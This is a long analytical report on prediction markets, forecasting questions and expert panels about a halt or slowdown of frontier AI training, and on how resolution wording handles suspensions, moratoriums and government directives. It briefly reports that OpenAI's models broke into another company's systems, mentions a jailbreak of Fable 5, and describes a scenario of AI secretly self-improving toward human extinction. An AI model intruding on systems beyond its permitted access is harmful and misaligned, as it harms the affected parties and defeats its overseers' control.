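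Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* includes a newer and narrower question. It resolves Yes if at least the United States and China sign an agreement before 2027 that restricts frontier AI research to reduce the risk of human extinction. The price rose from 6% in March 2026 to 8% in May. Only 11 people had traded in the whole market, which has many other options, so even fewer may have bet on this one. An AI program manages the market.

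Manifold also has a market on a much weaker event, *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark*. Its price implies a 25% chance that official talks between the two governments will produce a commitment to a shared technical test for AI safety by the end of 2027. No one had traded, so the 25% is only the opening price.

### Other events called a "moratorium"

In these markets, "moratorium" can mean a stop to training, a stop to building data centres, or a ban on state AI laws. Only a stop to training counts as a halt here, and a ban on state laws would remove restrictions on AI companies. A list of "AI moratorium odds" that mixes the three therefore doesn't show how likely a halt is.

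A 2025 proposal in Congress would have banned American states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed it from that summer's budget bill, according to State of AI, an annual survey of the industry. Metaculus users had put the chance that the bill would become law with a ban of at least five years at 0.1%, with 19 forecasters. Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* (2025), which covers the period until 2030, was at 34% in December 2025, with five traders. Both questions are about a ban on state AI laws, so neither number, nor the difference between them, measures the odds of a halt on training.

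A moratorium on data centres is easy to confuse with a halt on training because companies train their models in data centres. Polymarket's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* resolves Yes if a bill becomes law by 31 December 2026 that suspends approvals for new AI data centres, or major expansions of them, "anywhere in the United States". A suspension that covers all data centres also counts, and it doesn't matter when the suspension takes effect or whether a court blocks it.

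The contract opened in December 2025. It was at 25.5% around 12 March 2026, according to PolyPulse, another price tracker. On 24 April it was at 81%, up 33 points in a week, according to Orrery. By mid-May, a Yes share cost between 91 and 95 cents, although most of the trades that Struct lists were for less than $100.

Some of April's rise was probably a response to Maine's legislature, which passed a bill that month to stop permits for data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. The bill would have been the first statewide measure of its kind. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), but the price kept rising afterwards.

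The most likely reason for the high price is the word "anywhere" in the contract. A Polymarket summary from May, when the price was 91.8%, cited 54 local moratoriums across 20 states. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported moratoriums in more than 100 localities over the previous year, including a Kentucky county that had stopped taking applications indefinitely. If a county ordinance counts as a bill that has become law, the event had already happened many times. Yet Struct shows that the contract was still open in June, with 260 traders and $38,162 in trades. The price therefore partly reflected how traders expected the resolver to interpret "anywhere".

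Events since then have made the contract's wording even more awkward. On 4 June, New York's legislature passed a one-year stop to state permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Kathy Hochul responded on 14 July with an executive order, as Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains. The order suspends environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). It was the country's first statewide moratorium, but it did not clearly satisfy the contract, which covers moratoriums anywhere in the country, because an executive order is not a bill. The legislature's bill would satisfy the contract if Hochul also signed it before the end of the year.

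Texas followed in September, when Governor Greg Abbott issued another executive order, barring new data centres from connecting to the electricity grid during an audit (McGuireWoods, 2026). Abbott lifted the order after losing the November election, according to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026). It is unclear whether Polymarket's contract has resolved.

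None of these measures halted a training run. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier calculation would draw well over 100 megawatts, so New York's order would apply to a new building for it. But the owner could build in another state or train in an existing data centre.

A national ban on data center construction would matter more, because it would eventually limit the size of training runs. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one in March 2026, to last until Congress passes laws that protect the public from the dangers of AI, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Even a national ban would only slow training at first, because existing clusters could keep running. Polymarket's contract does not distinguish between a national ban like the one Sanders proposed and a state ban meant to protect the water supply.

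### Whether the odds are consistent

If every outcome that meets a strict rule also meets a looser one, the strict event cannot be more likely than the looser one over the same period. The table lists the main open questions roughly from strictest to loosest. The last column gives the equivalent annual rate, calculated as before.

| Event | Platform | Odds | Deadline | Participation | Annual rate |
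|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international moratorium on frontier AGI development | Manifold | 23% (March 2026) | 1 January 2034 | 9 traders | 3.3% |
| US–China agreement restricting frontier research | Manifold | 8% (May 2026) | 1 January 2027 | At most 11 traders | About 12% |
| US–China treaty that controls or monitors AI | Metaculus | 20% (October 2024) | 2030 | Unknown | About 4% |
| Federal law with any of four AI provisions | Polymarket, via ClearMarket | 9% (3 June 2026) | 31 December 2026 | 597 traders | 15% |
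| Federal law with any of Kalshi's provisions | Kalshi, via ClearMarket | 17% (3 June 2026) | 1 January 2027 | About $7,100 traded | 27% |
| Law against new data centres anywhere in the United States | Polymarket | 91.8% (May 2026) | 31 December 2026 | 260 traders | About 98% |

The annual rates follow a sensible broad pattern, with an enforced international halt the lowest and a law against data centres somewhere in the United States the highest. A federal law with any of Polymarket's four provisions is between four and five times as likely per year as the international halt. A president might join an international halt by executive order, so the halt wouldn't necessarily require a federal law, but one would still expect the law to be much more likely.

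The data-centre prices are consistent with each other only on a generous reading of Polymarket's rule, in which local ordinances count. CoinRithm's *Will any state enact a data center moratorium in 2026?* (2026) showed Kalshi's contract at 54% in June, and Polymarket's price had been 38 points higher a few weeks earlier. Kalshi's contract covers only statewide measures but accepts executive orders as well as bills, so New York's order appears to have satisfied it in July. If local ordinances don't count on Polymarket, almost anything that satisfies Polymarket's rule would also satisfy Kalshi's, with a federal law as the main exception. Polymarket's price should then have been hardly any higher than Kalshi's. Either Polymarket's traders expected local ordinances to count, or one of the prices was badly wrong. Kalshi's is more suspect, because its market had only about $30 on offer.

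The enforced moratorium can be compared with the US–China treaty, because if all four major powers adopted a binding halt, the United States and China would almost certainly be party to a treaty that controls AI. Metaculus' figures for 2030 and 2035 imply about a 28% chance of any such treaty by the start of 2034, so Manifold's 23% for the moratorium is just low enough to be consistent. But if the halt needed China's agreement, the two figures together would imply about a four-in-five chance that any such treaty would be an enforced halt. That is very hard to believe, since a simple reporting treaty would also count. Manifold's traders may have given a lot of weight to a coalition that acts without China, or the 23% may be too high. The Metaculus figures are also 17 months older than Manifold's.

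The odds of a US–China agreement fail the test more plainly. Metaculus' rate of about 4% a year implies a chance of less than 3% that the two countries would conclude any treaty controlling or monitoring AI between mid-May 2026 and the end of the year. Manifold gave 8% to an agreement that must restrict frontier research because of extinction risk. A signed agreement need not be a formal treaty, which could explain a small part of the difference, and opinion may have shifted since October 2024. A simpler explanation is that few people traded in Manifold's market, and they had little to gain by correcting the price.

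## Whether partial and voluntary slowdowns count

The suspensions of August and September 2026, Anthropic's six-week delay and the industry's endorsements of pacing all fall between ordinary development and a halt. A question about a halt could resolve Yes or No on such an event, depending on a few words in its resolution criteria and on who interprets them.

### The clauses of a halt question

Few forecasting questions have a complete resolution rule, which would specify who must act, what must stop, above what threshold, for how long, for what reason, with what legal force and on whose evidence.

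Question-writers usually name the companies whose actions count. Metaculus 21270 listed three and Kalshi's contract lists four, so a stop by Meta or a Chinese developer would not count under either. A question could instead cover every laboratory that, in the past two years, has carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever. New companies would then qualify as they grew, but the size of their runs would have to be estimated. It also matters whether one company's stop is enough or all must stop. Two Metaculus users, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), avoided that choice by asking separately whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would stop training a language model because of a dangerous capability. The question closed at the end of 2024, and all three parts resolved No.

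The rules differ most in what has to stop. Metaculus 21270 counted only a stop to "all training runs above a certain size". Kalshi's rules are broader, since "any model" includes a single suspended run and "any other AI research" extends beyond training. Manifold's question about an international moratorium is inconsistent. Its introduction covers a ban on "training or deploying" frontier systems, but its detailed conditions mention only training and limits on computing power or capability. A government ban on selling frontier models that let companies keep training them would fit the introduction but probably fail the conditions.

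Metaculus let the company choose the "certain size". Manifold's question about US restrictions required the government to specify a threshold, but allowed it to use parameters, computation or performance. The unit matters because two models with the same number of parameters can take very different amounts of computation to train. By the approximation given earlier, training a model with 100 billion parameters, the question's own example, takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations with 2 trillion fragments of text and 1.8 × 10^25, or 15 times as many, with 30 trillion. A parameter limit would treat both runs alike. The RAND Forecasting Initiative was more precise when it asked whether anyone would train a model with at least 10^27 operations before June 2027. It also specified the evidence it would accept, which is either a developer's own statement or an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

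None of these halt questions sets a minimum duration. A six-month minimum, as in the 2023 letter, would have excluded all three suspensions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in August and September. Some organisers of expert panels ask about the length of a delay instead.

Small differences in the wording about motives can change how a question resolves. Metaculus required a company to stop "citing safety reasons", so its statement was enough. Kalshi requires a stop "for safety reasons", which concerns the actual motive. A company that ran out of chips but blamed safety would therefore satisfy the Metaculus wording but not Kalshi's. The reverse is true of a company that stopped for safety without saying so. Manifold's question about large technology companies is stricter than both, because the company must cite safety as "the primary reason". The US question does not require any particular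 reason.

The US question concerns only the government's commitment, "not the actual implementation or enforcement", whereas the international question requires a restriction that is "binding or enforced, not merely advisory". An order that nobody carried out could therefore satisfy the US question but not the international one.

A rule that depends on an announcement misses any stop that a company keeps secret. It also lets the company influence the outcome through its choice of words. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets from early 2026, describes how the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase ended a call with investors by reciting words that traders had bet would come up. An AI company could similarly choose whether to call a two-week interruption a "pause" or "maintenance".

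### Six cases under four rules

The table applies four of these rules to six hypothetical events. Two of the questions have closed, so the verdicts concern only their wording and assume that each event happens before the deadline. A company imposes the cap on itself in the two company columns, and governments impose it in the other two. The national law is a US law. "Open" means the text supports either answer.

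| Event | Metaculus 21270 | Kalshi | Manifold, US restriction | Manifold, international moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders endorse a slower pace, but no run stops | No: no company announces a stop | No: all work continues | No: the government has not acted | No: no government has acted |
| One company delays the release of a finished model | No: a release is not a training run | Open: "development" may include preparing a release | No: a company made the decision | No: a company made the decision |
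| One company stops all its large runs for a week and cites safety | Yes: any duration is enough | Yes: training stopped for safety | No: a company made the decision | No: a company made the decision |
| A cap far above any current run | Open: there may be no run to stop | Open: there may be no run to stop | Yes: the government chooses the threshold | Yes, if the major powers enforce it |
| A binding law halts large runs in one country | Open: a company must also announce a stop and cite safety | Open: obeying a law may not be stopping "for safety reasons" | Yes: it is a legal restriction with a threshold | No: one country is not enough |
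| Governments sign a treaty that is not yet in force | No: no company announces a stop | No: all work continues | No: a treaty is not an order, statute or agency rule | Open: the treaty may not yet be "binding or enforced" |

No event is a clear Yes under all four rules, and six of the 24 verdicts are open. The delayed release is open under Kalshi's rule because the verdict depends on what the engineers do in the meantime. It should be No if they keep retraining the model to make it safer, since development continues, but it could be Yes if they put the model aside. Manifold's question about large technology companies avoids this problem by listing "delaying product releases" among the actions that count.

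The cap is marked as open in the company columns because it is unclear whether a company can stop something it isn't doing. A company would be giving something up only if it had planned a run above its new cap. A promise about the future is less likely to satisfy Kalshi's wording, "have paused", than Metaculus' "are pausing". The text is clearer for governments, because the international question explicitly includes systems that exceed the current state of the art, so a cap above every existing run falls within its scope.

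A national law could stop every large training run in the United States, and a question about whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would stop its runs could still resolve No if all three companies cited only the law as their reason. In practice, at least one would probably mention safety.

The signed treaty is a close call under the US rule. The question is about commitments, and a signature is a commitment in the ordinary sense, but the rule's list of acceptable forms doesn't include treaties. Under the international rule, a treaty that already set out inspections and penalties would be good evidence that governments intended to enforce it, even before it took effect.

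### The Fable 5 directive

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and argued that the flaws it exposed were minor.

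This was a restriction on use. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the company did not report any limit on training. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but even that would not have been a halt as defined here.

Metaculus 21270 and the international moratorium question would both clearly resolve No. The directive's legal form comes closer to satisfying the US question, which accepts a "legally binding decision" by a federal agency with jurisdiction over AI research. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls, which are binding. But the directive named two finished models and did not restrict training runs of any size, so the answer is still No.

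Kalshi's contract should also resolve No, though this is slightly less certain. Foreign researchers at Anthropic lost access to the company's most capable models, which could have interrupted some of their work. But Anthropic did not say that it had stopped any research, and it considered the order a misunderstanding, so it would be hard to argue that the company had stopped research for safety reasons.

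### The request to stop code-breaking research

In December 2026, news organisations reported that the US government had asked AI companies to stop some of their mathematical research. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the request came after Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. It was unclear whether all three companies stopped the work.

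A Reuters report of 7 December, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two unnamed people who said that all three companies had stopped. One of them said that Google's research had stopped in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October, so the stops began weeks before they became public. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarised an earlier New York Times account, in which the agency also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team working closely with it.

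Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a halt. In a joint statement on 5 December, they disclosed that both had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had restricted access to the findings (Anthropic, 2026). They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked AI labs to slow down and said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026).

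The request would count as a No under Metaculus 21270 because no training run stopped and no company announced a stop. It also would not meet the criteria of either government question, because it has no legal force. Reuters reported that the NSA was considering stricter rules, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a first look at significant findings. Even if those rules became binding, they would restrict one field of research, not large training runs.

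Kalshi's contract is much harder to judge because it covers "any other AI research". That phrase follows a list of ways to develop models, so it could mean only research into building AI. On that reading, using a finished model to study encryption would be mathematics and would not count. But the companies say in their joint statement that they test models' cryptographic abilities "to learn what they can do before we release them", and measuring what a model can do is AI research by almost any definition.

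The companies' motive is also open to dispute. Officials feared that China might steal the work, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". A resolver could treat national security as a kind of safety, or decide that the companies stopped because the government asked them to. If a small team continued the work, the resolver would also have to decide whether a reduction counted as a stop.

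The New York Times, the only source named in Solflare's version of the rule, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped. But the companies did not mention a stop in their joint statement, which the full terms would also accept as evidence, and the terms do not rank the sources. The answer would probably be Yes on a literal reading and No if judged by what buyers had in mind when the contract opened in December 2024. The dispute matters for this contract only if Kalshi had not already paid out over the training suspensions of August and September.

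VandeHei also reported that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" without public notice. If so, the government has already imposed slowdowns that no one resolving a public forecasting question could have counted at the time.

### Who applies the rules

Metaculus staff resolve the site's questions. If the criteria do not fit what happened, they can declare a question ambiguous or annul it, and then nobody's score changes. This is reasonable for a site without money at stake, but it removes the hardest cases from the forecasters' record.

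On Manifold, market creators may bet in the markets they resolve, though moderators can step in. Manifold's copy of Metaculus 21270 also invited "Trustworthy-ish users" to resolve it before Metaculus did if the outcome was clear. For the international moratorium question, if it is unclear whether a system is "frontier", the resolver should follow how governments or leading AI laboratories describe it, so the companies under restriction would help decide whether the restriction counted.

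Kalshi's employees propose and settle outcomes, according to ClearMarket, which gave the AI contract a B for the clarity of its rules. The terms allow Kalshi to review an outcome "at its sole discretion" and to determine payouts itself if the sources don't contain an answer. The terms also exclude revisions that a source makes after the contract expires.

That exclusion could matter a great deal if a news story is disputed. Astral Codex Ten describes a Kalshi market on Oscars viewership that the exchange settled using the first figure in The New York Times. The newspaper published a higher, more accurate figure the next day, but the result stood. If Kalshi had settled the AI contract on the newspaper's report about encryption research, a later correction would probably not have changed the payout either.

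Polymarket uses a more elaborate procedure, called the UMA oracle after the cryptocurrency behind it. Someone proposes an outcome, which stands unless another person disputes it. A dispute can lead to a vote among holders of UMA, who stake their coins on an answer. Voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners, so each voter has a reason to predict how the others will vote. Astral Codex Ten argues that the true answer is usually the easiest one to agree on, and that all holders want people to trust the oracle because the value of their coins depends on that trust.

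The system has failed at least once. In March 2025, traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States pushed for the market to resolve Yes, citing an apparent agreement that had already collapsed. A Polymarket employee recommended No two minutes before voting ended, too late to change the result, and then switched to Yes. Voters nearly always follow such recommendations, so Polymarket's staff have more influence than the formal procedure gives them.

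According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past decisions, voters interpret unclear rules by considering "how a reasonable participant would have understood the market at launch". This would matter for Polymarket's October contract on Anthropic, because headlines had by then used "pause" for OpenAI's and Anthropic's suspensions of reinforcement learning. A reasonable trader could therefore have expected a similar suspension to count. In a 2023 contract, the same wording would more naturally have meant the halt requested in the open letter.

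Two other precedents in the guide could decide a contract on a government halt. Voters want formal documents as proof of government decisions, so anonymous accounts of a request from the NSA would probably not be enough. Under the guide, an executive order must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, by noon the next day. If a president signed an order halting all frontier training on the last evening of a contract, the contract could still resolve No because the order was published late.

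According to the guide, voters do not always apply their principles consistently. In one motor-racing market, they waited for official results even though the rules allowed them to use credible news reports, but they accepted reports under a similar rule in a market on New York's mayoral primary. Until July 2025, a small group of UMA users also had a disproportionate influence on decisions.

Some question-writers have proposed a "resolution council" for events too complicated for a simple test. Its members would agree in advance to study the evidence and give their best judgement. They could decide, for instance, whether a safety gate had in practice stopped frontier training, which can't be determined from news reports or a compute threshold. But they would have to be willing to do the work years later, and forecasters would need to know who they were.

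### The case for and against discretion

The argument for discretion is that it lets resolvers follow a question's intent when the wording gives an absurd answer. Kalshi, for example, seems to have disregarded routine safety delays that fit its literal rule. More detailed rules would still require judgement, because nobody can foresee every case. A government request to stop AI-assisted code-breaking would have been hard to anticipate when the contract opened.

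Applying a market's rules literally can also give strange results. Polymarket defined an invasion of Venezuela as "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of" the country. In January 2026, American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and the market resolved No because the United States did not seem to be trying to hold territory. The resolution followed the definition, but a reader who saw only the market's title could easily have misunderstood it.

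The main objection to discretion is that traders end up forecasting the resolver's decision. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a clear halt and a 40% chance of only a borderline suspension. If traders think the resolver has a 20% chance of counting the suspension, the contract is worth 3% + 0.4 × 20%, or 11%. If a comment from the exchange raises that 20% to 80%, the contract is worth 35%, even though the chance of a clear halt is still 3%.

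Heavy betting on a market does not clarify an undefined term in its rules. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, but the rules did not define "suit". When he wore a jacket that was arguably a suit, UMA voters changed sides several times before settling on No.

Such disputes are rare. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, and attributes most of the famous disputes to honest disagreement about unclear rules. But halt questions are more prone to disputes than most, because borderline events are much more common than clear ones. Discretion does the least harm when the resolver publishes examples before trading starts and explains each difficult decision. These steps don't require a longer rule, and they give traders less reason to guess at the resolver's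 opinions.

### A wording that separates halt, slowdown and announcement

Most of the open verdicts arise because one question tries to cover several events. Three questions with shared definitions would work better:

Halts, slowdowns and announcements are resolved as separate questions. A frontier training run is a run, including later stages such as reinforcement learning, that uses or would use at least one-tenth of the computation in the largest run completed before the questions open. The organiser publishes that threshold in FLOP at the start and does not change it. A developer is any company that has completed a frontier training run in the previous two years. A halt occurs if a developer stops all its frontier training runs, and starts no new ones, for at least 90 consecutive days, either for stated safety or security reasons or because of a legal order. A slowdown occurs if a developer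 stops or postpones at least one frontier training run for at least 14 consecutive days for any of the same reasons. Both must begin before the deadline. An announcement counts if, before the deadline, a developer or a national government publicly commits itself to a halt or slowdown and gives a start date. Delayed releases, limits on access to finished models, and stops to other research do not count, and a cap counts only if it stops or postpones a planned run for the required time. The resolver may use statements by developers or governments, Epoch AI's estimates of computation, and news reports based on documents or named people, including evidence that appears up to 120 days after the deadline. Three judges, named when the questions open, decide unclear cases and publish their reasons.

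The 120 days give a stop that begins just before the deadline time to last the required 90 days, and leave a month for evidence to appear. Every halt also satisfies the slowdown question, so the probability of a halt should never be higher than that of a slowdown. An announcement is a separate matter, because a government can break its promise and a company can stop without telling anyone.

Under this wording, Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run would probably count as both a slowdown and an announcement. OpenAI's two-week suspension in August would count as a slowdown if the affected runs were large enough. The Fable 5 directive and the stop to encryption research would not count for any of the three questions. A signed treaty with a start date would count as an announcement until a developer stopped.

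Organisers could ask whether one developer, all developers in a country, or all developers worldwide will halt training, and the odds should fall as the scope widens. Whatever the scope, judges would have to decide what a company had planned before it postponed a training run. Companies rarely publish their training schedules, so a developer could describe an ordinary technical delay as a safety measure, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise.

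## Estimates from panels of forecasters

Two commissioned panels have estimated the odds of measures that could halt or slow frontier training, one in spring 2023 and one in late 2026. Much larger groups of superforecasters and AI experts have answered many questions about AI, but almost none about a halt.

### The 2023 workshop

Soon after the pause letter, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop that started from four imagined versions of 2030. In "The Pause Perdures", society has chosen to limit AI, and no system is much more capable than GPT-4. In "Gatekeeper", an international body owns the only superintelligent system, and a global agreement prevents rivals. Competition continues in the other two scenarios. In one, people hand over more and more decisions to AI until conditions deteriorate around 2028. The other ends in human extinction after a company secretly uses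 AI to improve itself.

Experts listed the developments most likely to push the world towards each scenario, and the organisers wrote questions about policies that might affect those developments. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster then answered the questions with probabilities. Most questions came in pairs. A team might estimate the chance of a policy with and without an earlier AI disaster, or the chance of a dangerous development with and without a policy.

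| Event | Median forecast | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on the computation allowed in training runs | 15% | 2027 | No federal limit |
| Required reporting of large training runs | 15% | 2026 | Ordered in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| Restrictions on access to models through an API | 7% | 2027 | No such rule known |
| Those restrictions plus a ban on publishing powerful models | 5% | 2027 | No such rules known |
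| Chip firmware that tracks usage | 7% | 2028 | Open |
| Three of the largest laboratories jointly commit to constrain AI development or deployment | 50% | 2027 | No such statement |
| US–China treaty on mutual transparency about large training runs | 16% | 2030 | Open |

The closest figure to the odds of a halt is the 15% for limits on computation, which covers any limit, even one far above what developers were using. The participants expected a limit to let weaker laboratories catch up. They put the chance of more than ten laboratories at the forefront in 2030 at 68% with a limit and 51% without one. Those who discussed the policy thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh any harm from the extra competition.

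The participants were worried about programs such as Auto-GPT, then a few weeks old, which call a language model repeatedly and act on its answers. They estimated a 90% chance that such programs would learn to improve their own code if governments did not restrict access to AI models through APIs, the interfaces that let programs send requests to them. Restricting API access, which would limit the use of models but not their training, lowered the estimate to 67%, and adding a ban on publishing powerful models lowered it to 60%. The participants therefore considered API restrictions among the most useful policies available, but gave them only a 7% chance of adoption.

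The participants put the chance of US limits on computation by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first and 10% if it did not. They reasoned that a shock could win support for policies that politicians would otherwise consider too extreme. The organisers' own story of how a lasting pause might begin also starts with a shock. Terrorists use a model at the level of GPT-5 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal brings governments together.

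However, the definition of "moderate catastrophe" was weak. It covered any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, that led a senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. The participants thought there was an 80% chance of one by 2030. If that risk was constant, the chance of one by the start of 2025 was about a third, and the overall chance of limits by then was 0.33 × 30% + 0.67 × 10%, or about 17%. That is higher than the 15% they gave for 2027, which should be at least as high because it includes any limits in place by 2025. A two-point discrepancy is unremarkable with five or six people answering each question, but it shows that the estimates are rough.

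The workshop's participants were too sceptical about reporting, which President Biden ordered within about six months, and apparently too hopeful about a joint commitment by the laboratories. They gave the commitment a 50% chance, five times what Metaculus users at one point gave a similar question. The workshop's question allowed an extra year and also counted limits on deployment, but those differences don't seem large enough to explain the gap. The participants also gave Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis about a 25% chance each of publicly opposing an AI race by 2025. Both endorsed slower progress in September 2026.

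The organisers' pause scenario also assumed that China would be at least five years behind the United States and would not yet have matched GPT-4 when the pause began. Chinese companies had released models stronger than the original GPT-4 by early 2025. Forecasters who considered the same problem in 2026 had to assume a much smaller American lead.

### The Swift Centre's forecast of a delay

The most detailed panel forecast appeared on 8 December 2026. Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder, commissioned it from the Swift Centre. EA Forum's *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting* describes the centre as a non-profit that publishes forecasts by expert forecasters and finance professionals. Oscar summarised the forecast for the funder in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*.

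TED-AI, short for "top-expert-dominating AI", means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The panel estimated the chance that deliberate pacing would delay TED-AI by at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months. Members gave one set of estimates for pacing mandated by the US government and another for any deliberate pacing, including voluntary measures by companies.

The panel's pooled forecast was a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind would cause a delay of a year or more. Oscar calculates that the forecast has a mean delay of about eight months and a median of about four. The panel's chance of a delay must therefore be above 50% for one month or more, between 19% and 50% for six months or more, and at most 19% for two years or more. For a delay of any given length, the chance from government mandates alone should be no higher than the chance from all causes.

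These odds cover slowdowns as well as halts, because either can cause the same delay. If TED-AI is *T* months away at the normal pace, and developers cut their pace to a fraction *r* of normal until they reach it, the delay is *T* × (1/*r* − 1) months. A one-year delay requires cutting the pace to two-thirds of normal if TED-AI is 24 months away, to half if it is 12 months away, and to one-third if it is six months away. The closer TED-AI is, the closer developers must come to a halt to delay it by a year.

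A year-long halt by every leading developer would delay TED-AI by about a year, or somewhat less if researchers kept finding better methods during the halt. The panel's odds of such a halt before TED-AI arrives are therefore at most roughly 19%, and probably well below that, since the 19% figure also includes slowdowns.

The question has no calendar deadline, so the 19% cannot be converted to an annual rate and compared with the market prices. The question would also be very hard to resolve, because if TED-AI arrives in 2029, nobody will be able to observe when it would have arrived without pacing.

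### Why the panel's members disagreed

The members split into two groups on whether government mandates would cause a delay of at least one month. Four put the chance at 25–30% and four at 55–70%. The average of all eight must be between 40% and 50%, though no member's own forecast fell in that range. The pooled figure is a compromise between two views of how soon TED-AI will come.

The lower group tended to expect TED-AI soonest. A law can delay TED-AI only if it takes effect before TED-AI exists, and a government needs time to notice a problem, agree on a response and enforce it. If TED-AI arrived in 2027, Congress would have about a year to do all of this.

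The members thought state governments were more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing but less able to cause a major delay. Federal pacing would be more effective, but it needs either the president's support or a two-thirds majority in both chambers of Congress to override a veto, so the president's opposition could block most of the routes to a long delay.

For pacing of any kind, some members thought that companies' existing measures might already have guaranteed a month's delay. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run is the obvious candidate, but a delay at one company does not necessarily delay TED-AI by the same amount. If Anthropic would have reached TED-AI first, with a rival four weeks behind, a six-week postponement means the rival gets there first and TED-AI arrives only four weeks later. If the rival was already ahead, the postponement does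 not delay TED-AI at all. The effect depends largely on whether other companies slow down too.

Longer delays are harder to achieve voluntarily because more companies have to take part. One or two can slow down on their own for a few weeks, but if the leaders slow down for much longer, every company just behind them has a chance to overtake. Panel members noted that industry-wide coordination may need government action, and that governments are more likely to act after a catastrophe caused by AI. Participants in the 2023 workshop had reached much the same conclusion. By late 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems and several training suspensions had followed, but evidently half the panel still did not expect a government to impose even a month's delay.

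The members disagreed most about whether a one-year delay would become a two-year delay, with estimates of the chance ranging from 17% to 80%. Multiplying those estimates by the pooled 19% chance of a one-year delay gives a chance of a two-year delay between about 3% and 15%.

Oscar attributes much of this range to different views about China. If the United States slows down alone, its lead shrinks every month, so a forecaster who expects China to catch up quickly will expect the US government to abandon the policy. Someone who thinks China is further behind, or that the two countries are likely to agree on pacing, will find a second year of delay more plausible. Oscar also suggests that the panel may have underrated the chance that a short pause would lead to a longer one, by giving people time to recognise the danger and pass a law.

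### From a delay to a date

Oscar combined the panel's forecast with predictions by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts when AI will reach various milestones. The calculation has four steps.

1. It starts with each author's probability distribution for the arrival of TED-AI, from the project's August 2026 model runs. The model, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe, now draws partly on how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers at the leading companies.
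2. It shifts each distribution to match the author's newer median and newer probability for the end of 2027. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.
3. It draws a random delay from the Swift panel's pooled forecast for any deliberate pacing, filling in the values between the four thresholds.
4. It adds the delay to an arrival date drawn from the author's distribution. Repeating this many times produces a new distribution with a later median.

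The medians became seven to nine months later. For example, an author whose median was the end of December 2027 would now have a median between late July and late September 2028. The AI Futures Project has not endorsed the result.

The median delay is four months, but it moves the median date by about twice as much. A simplified example shows why. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a four-month delay and a 20% chance of a 24-month delay. The median delay is four months and the mean is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 24, or eight months, as in the Swift forecast. If TED-AI were known to be due in exactly 24 months, the delay would move the median to 28 months, a shift of four.

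If TED-AI is instead equally likely to arrive at any time in the next four years, the median is again 24 months. With the delays, the chance of arrival within *t* months, for *t* between 24 and 48, becomes 0.8 × (*t* − 4)/48 + 0.2 × (*t* − 24)/48, which simplifies to (*t* − 8)/48. This reaches 50% when *t* is 32, so the median moves by eight months, the mean delay. The long delays affect the median in this case because they push some arrivals from well before it to well after it. The shift can exceed the mean delay if the chance of arrival in each month is already falling at the median, which may be why some of the project's medians moved by nine months.

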